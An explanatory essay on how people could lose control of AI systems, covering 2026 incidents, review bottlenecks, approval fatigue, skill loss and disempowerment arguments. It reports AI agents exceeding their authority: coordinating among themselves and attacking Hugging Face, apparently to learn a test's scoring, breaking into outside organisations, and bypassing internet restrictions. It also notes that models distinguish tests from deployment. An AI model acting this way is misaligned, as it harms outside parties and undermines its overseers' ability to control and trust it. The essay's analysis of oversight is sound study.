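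The game describes a machine's reasons but not its power. People can put the switch where the machine cannot reach it, whatever it calculates. They can also reduce their own errors by taking more time, consulting experts or using other systems to check a proposal. Nobody programs today's language models to work out expected values for their users in this way, so the game is more useful for showing what designers should aim for than for predicting what a particular model will do.

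### Agents outside their authority in 2026

In 2026 several AI agents took unauthorised actions outside their makers' own systems. In the largest known incident, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack.

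Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. This is very close to what Wiener feared. OpenAI could stop the agents, and did so once it knew, but the attack was already over. The communication between agents is also worrying for anyone who hopes to use AI systems to police each other.

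METR found that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. This fits LeCun and Zador's view that machines have no lust for power, but an ordinary goal and a poor choice of means were enough to lead to an attack.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during faulty tests that went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Harmful software from one of the models ran on 15 outside systems. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. Anthropic halted its external cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access during training and questioned an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped the training run. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI then shelved the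 planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authority in internal tests.

Britain's AI Security Institute compared two OpenAI models in a simulation, as The Next Web reported in September. With some safeguards switched off, an early version of GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older and less capable GPT-5.6 Sol. The test counted completed attacks, so part of the difference may be that GPT-6 Astra was better at finishing the attacks it started, rather than less obedient.

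### The conditions for losing control

The *International AI Safety Report* reserves the term "loss of control" for something worse than these incidents. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* quotes its definition, which requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". In 2026 the developers regained control of their agents. Uuk and colleagues describe three levels: deviation, where the harm is limited and people can easily stop it; bounded loss of control, where the harm is severe but people can still stop it; and strict loss of control, where the harm is severe and very hard to stop. On this scale, the known incidents were closest to deviations, though the organisations whose systems the agents entered may have considered them serious.

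Bengio and colleagues treat loss of control as depending on three conditions: a system's ability to undermine control, its tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. A wide capability gap makes the ability more likely but doesn't establish the tendency or the opportunity. A system can also undermine control without being better than people at everything. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed only enough skill at breaking into computers and a test that failed to contain them.

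The tendency is the hardest of the three conditions to measure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends studying whether AI systems have abilities that undermine control, how often they use them, and why. But Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model that behaves well in a test may therefore behave differently afterwards.

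Opportunity depends most directly on people, who decide what a system can reach and how long it can run without supervision. Wider access makes an agent more useful, so developers and their clients have a commercial reason to keep extending that access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also counts passively ceding control as a loss of control, which can happen without any system resisting people.

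## How handing over decisions can erode control

People can lose control of their work without anyone deciding to give it up, through steps that can each make sense to the person taking them. A company hands a task to an agent because the agent does it faster or better than the staff. Someone checks the results, but checking takes time that a rival may not spend. After months without a serious mistake, the checks become a formality. The people who used to do the task leave or get out of practice, and eventually the company depends on the agent too much to switch it off.

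### When review becomes the bottleneck

Suppose a software company has 20 engineers who each work 40 hours a week, or 800 hours in all. Each code change takes one engineer seven hours to write and another an hour to review, so the company finishes 100 changes a week. Agents then take over the writing, but engineers still instruct them, sort out problems and review the changes. The table shows how many changes the company can finish a week as instructing agents and sorting out problems take less time, with either an hour or six minutes of review per change.

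| Hours to produce a change | Changes a week, one-hour review | Share of time spent on that review | Changes a week, six-minute review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 100 | 12.5% | 113 |
| 1 | 400 | 50% | 727 |
| 0.1 | 727 | 91% | 4,000 |

Once a change takes less than an hour to produce, the engineers spend most of their time on review. If they review each change for a full hour, they can never finish more than 800 a week, however good the agents become. A careless rival could finish only 13% more changes than a careful company when people wrote the program, but it can finish five and a half times as many when agents do nearly all the writing. The temptation to cut precautions, which the racing models also describe, therefore grows as the agents improve.

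Suppose each change takes an hour to produce, and the company now chooses quick reviews and lets half its engineers go. The remaining ten finish about 364 changes a week. Without the agents, they could write and fully review only 50, provided they still had the skills. The company could still turn the agents off, but doing so would cut its output by 86%.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose technical chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of changes each engineer completed. The study covered 196,212 proposed changes by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The company reached its goal in the tenth month. By then the volume of changes was 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but there were only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the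 share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise. The missing reviews may have caught little, or the new faults may be ones that don't lead to reversals, such as code that is hard to maintain. The study by He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality but could not rule out hidden problems. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, and its developers chose when to start using them, so other companies may not see the same gains.

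### How approval becomes routine

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. But Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

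The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the approval requests with an automated check, which it says did much better than people. Even so, a fall from 17% to 5% within a session is what one would expect if clicking "approve" had become a habit.

People examine some requests more closely than others. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code asked them to approve, perhaps because a plan contains something worth judging. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes another study by the company, in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often, so they were still supervising, but in a different way. Interrupting only works if someone is watching and has time to act before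 the harm is done, so it wouldn't stop a single command that deletes a database.

### Skills that people stop using

The best-known recent evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began regularly using AI at the end of 2021 to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The ASCO Post reports that in 1,443 examinations without AI, the doctors found adenomas 28.4% of the time before the change and 22.4% afterwards. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

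Lost skill may not be the whole explanation. Healthcare in Europe reports that the rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had managed without it a few months earlier. The analysis adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the workload or some other feature of the patients may also have changed.

Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could ask an AI for help. People asked more often when help cost less. Those who had asked did worse once the help was gone, and worse than their earlier scores suggested they would. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, although Wu and colleagues tried to account for this by estimating each person's initial ability. An employer who sees only assisted work could easily overestimate how well staff would manage alone.

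The effect seems to depend on how people use the help. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest site, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, but this was not true of those on the rosters of leading student competitions. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers, of whom 36.9% described doing work that had been beyond them before. Some also said they had learned new skills with AI, but the survey did not test their abilities. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale. Experiments can measure learning only in small groups, while records of AI use at work cover huge numbers of people but don't measure what they learn.

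Losing a skill matters when the people losing it are supposed to check the system or take over if it fails. Other losses may not matter at all. Few people can harness a horse, and hardly anyone suffers for it.

### From tools to agents

A company could try to avoid these problems by letting AI systems advise but not act. Holden Karnofsky, then a charity analyst, proposed a version of this, using Google Maps as his example. The program works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides what to do. Karnofsky called such a system a tool, as distinct from an agent, which would work out the same answer and then act on it.

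In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argues that AI systems that act on their own will outcompete those that only advise people, partly because they are faster. If a person takes up half the time needed to make a trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of the process. As programs improve, a firm gains more by removing the person, even if the replacement is worse in some other respect. Trading firms removed people, and in 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes before anyone stopped it. Branwen adds that people who oversee programs get out of practice and eventually spoil more decisions than they correct, as happened when people overruled chess engines.

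The other reason is that the ability to act makes a system more intelligent. It learns faster if it can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiments to run. An agent can also behave like a tool by only answering questions, so with enough experience to learn when acting helps, it should do at least as well as any tool.

The argument about speed is better supported than the argument about intelligence, and the software company is an example of it. The argument about intelligence groups together very different actions. Choosing which parts of a document to read closely gives a system no power over anyone, but being able to spend money does, and developers can allow the first without the second. Branwen also accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

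A system that is barred from acting can still have effects. Google Maps controls no traffic lights, but it can clog a side street because thousands of drivers follow its directions. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk becomes an actor as its user stops questioning it. The harm an answer can do depends on how far the user trusts the system, and the system's answers increase that trust over time. So even if a developer shows before release that no single answer can do much harm, that may not remain true after release.

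### Breeding and natural selection

Competition also affects which AI systems survive. Natural selection requires that things vary, pass on their traits, and succeed or fail partly because of those traits. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems meet these conditions, since developers copy the successful ones and drop the rest. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it will tend to make more money, and other companies will copy it. Hendrycks expects that over many generations this process will favour agents that deceive people, gather power and avoid being switched off. He thinks companies will check their agents carefully at first, then stop "in the name of efficiency" after months without needing to correct them.

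In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry (2025) summarises a reply he wrote with fellow philosopher Simon Friederich. They agree that AI systems meet the basic conditions for natural selection, but point out that dogs do too, and people have bred most dogs to be friendly. They argue that the result depends on who decides which animals reproduce. For AI, developers decide which models to build on, and neither customers nor governments want a model that turns on them. Boudry adds that airlines have become much safer despite fierce competition, because passengers care about safety above all. He does agree with Hendrycks that letting superintelligent systems compete for survival without human direction would be dangerous.

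The reply answers the claim that competition by itself makes AI systems selfish well, but breeders can select only for what they notice. Breeding pugs for flat faces also produced dogs that struggle to breathe, which nobody wanted. Similarly, a company that keeps the agent with the best quarterly results may keep one that hides its mistakes, unless somebody checks how it got those results. Customers may never learn that an agent broke the law, whereas they would hear about a plane crash. Human direction therefore protects people only while they keep up the checks that competition encourages them to drop.

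### When the work is building the next system

AI research differs from other work that people hand over because the system doing it helps build its own successor. If an agent writes faulty accounting software, people can repair it. But a mistake an agent makes while training a model can end up in the next agent, and perhaps also in the tests people would use to find the mistake.

Hendrycks expects people to have less influence over how AI systems behave once AI runs AI development. He also points out that selection depends on the number of generations, not the number of years. Suppose each new model has a 2% chance of acquiring a serious flaw that nobody notices and that all later models inherit. The chance of at least one such flaw is 18% after ten models and 64% after fifty. Fifty models would take 25 years at two a year, but less than a year at one a week. People would find and repair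 some of the flaws, but they would have less time in each generation.

Researchers can still choose what to build, compare new models with old ones and stop a training run. But these powers give them less control if they depend on the agents to interpret the results. Someone who has never trained a model without agents may be unable to tell a sound explanation from a merely plausible one. A waiting period before a new model does research would help only if people used the time to examine the model themselves. Automated approval is already the default when staff at Anthropic, a frontier developer, use Claude Code.

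### The economy, culture and the state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. It argues that institutions serve people fairly well both because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people's work and thought. This need is easy to overlook because nobody has lived in a society without it.

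In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI systems did most of the work, most people would lose their wages, and with them much of their influence over what the economy produces. Culture has depended on people too. If a belief ruined everyone who held it, eventually nobody would be left to spread it, but AI systems could keep spreading it. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. States that live on oil revenue can be less responsive to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues think the same might happen in states that live on taxes from AI companies.

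"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that the economy, culture and government are unlikely to correct one another. If a government supports everyone who has lost their wages, those people depend on the government, but it no longer depends on their taxes. The outcome could be a rich society in which people have little say, or one in which they cannot afford land and energy because AI systems make more profitable use of them. Either could happen even if each AI system did what its own users asked.

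*How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper on liability for AI agents, answers that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Retired people do little paid work, but governments are careful not to offend them because they vote, which supports this argument. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that votes count only because human officials, judges and soldiers respect the result, and that AI might replace those people too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that formal authority could persist after real influence has gone. But it regards disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way of regaining that influence, which is much more severe than being outvoted or badly governed for a time.

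Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that in such scenarios every feedback makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička notes that people have usually reacted to new technologies by organising, resisting and changing the rules. This is a serious objection to the scenario as a forecast, but the timing of any resistance would matter greatly. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so people who waited until AI could do their jobs would have lost one of their best ways to resist.

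If shareholders still own the companies that run on AI, power may pass to a small group of people instead of to machines. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. The first people to lose influence may therefore lose it to other people with better tools, though for everyone outside that small group, this would feel much the same as losing control to machines.

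### Arrangements that have kept people in charge

People have handed over many decisions without losing authority over them. Autopilots do most of the flying on airliners, but pilots can disconnect them, airlines make pilots practise for emergencies, and independent investigators examine crashes. Computers make most trades on stock markets, but exchanges stop trading when prices fall too fast. Companies rely on auditors who know far more about accounting than most shareholders do, but an auditor who approves false accounts can be sued or lose the right to practise.

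People can lose control of an automated system even when they keep the authority to take over from it. In 2009, the autopilot of an Air France jet disconnected over the Atlantic when ice blocked its speed sensors. The crew lost control of an aircraft that could still fly, and all 228 people on board died. Some pilots had too little practice at taking over, and the American regulator later urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often.

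Liability helps by making a company pay for harm it would otherwise ignore. In the software company, suppose 2% of changes contain a serious fault, and that an hour's review catches all the faults while a six-minute review catches half. The longer review then takes 90 extra hours for each extra fault caught. If a fault wastes 20 hours of the company's time, the company will choose the quick review, even if the same fault wastes 500 hours of its customers' time. If it has to compensate the customers, the full review becomes cheaper. But liability is much less effective against harm that nobody can trace or that exceeds the company's total assets, and the harm from a serious loss of control could do both.

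Maintaining the ability to revert takes less time than full review. If the engineers worked without agents one day a month, they would use about 5% of their time and find out what they had forgotten. Ten engineers still couldn't do by hand what they now do with agents, so the company would also have to plan to produce less or keep an older system that it trusts.

Independent checks don't have to cover every change. If the company finishes 4,000 changes a week and fully reviews 100 chosen at random, it will find about two faulty ones and learn whether quality is slipping. But any particular change has only a 2.5% chance of being picked, so a sample is poor protection against a single disastrous change. People have to examine the most dangerous changes individually, and Anthropic still recommends this for high-stakes changes to working systems. An automated checker can look at the rest, provided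 it doesn't tend to miss the same faults as the agent whose work it checks.

Competition does not always destroy such arrangements. Boudry credits airline safety mainly to passengers' preferences and nuclear safety largely to public fear of radiation. Regulators in both industries also set rules for every competitor in a country, such as the two-pilot rule for large passenger flights. Customers of a software company rarely see how it reviews its agents' work, so their preferences protect them much less. A common rule could require human review of dangerous changes and regular practice without agents. Companies not covered by the rule would have an advantage, which would grow as agents took over more of the work other than review.
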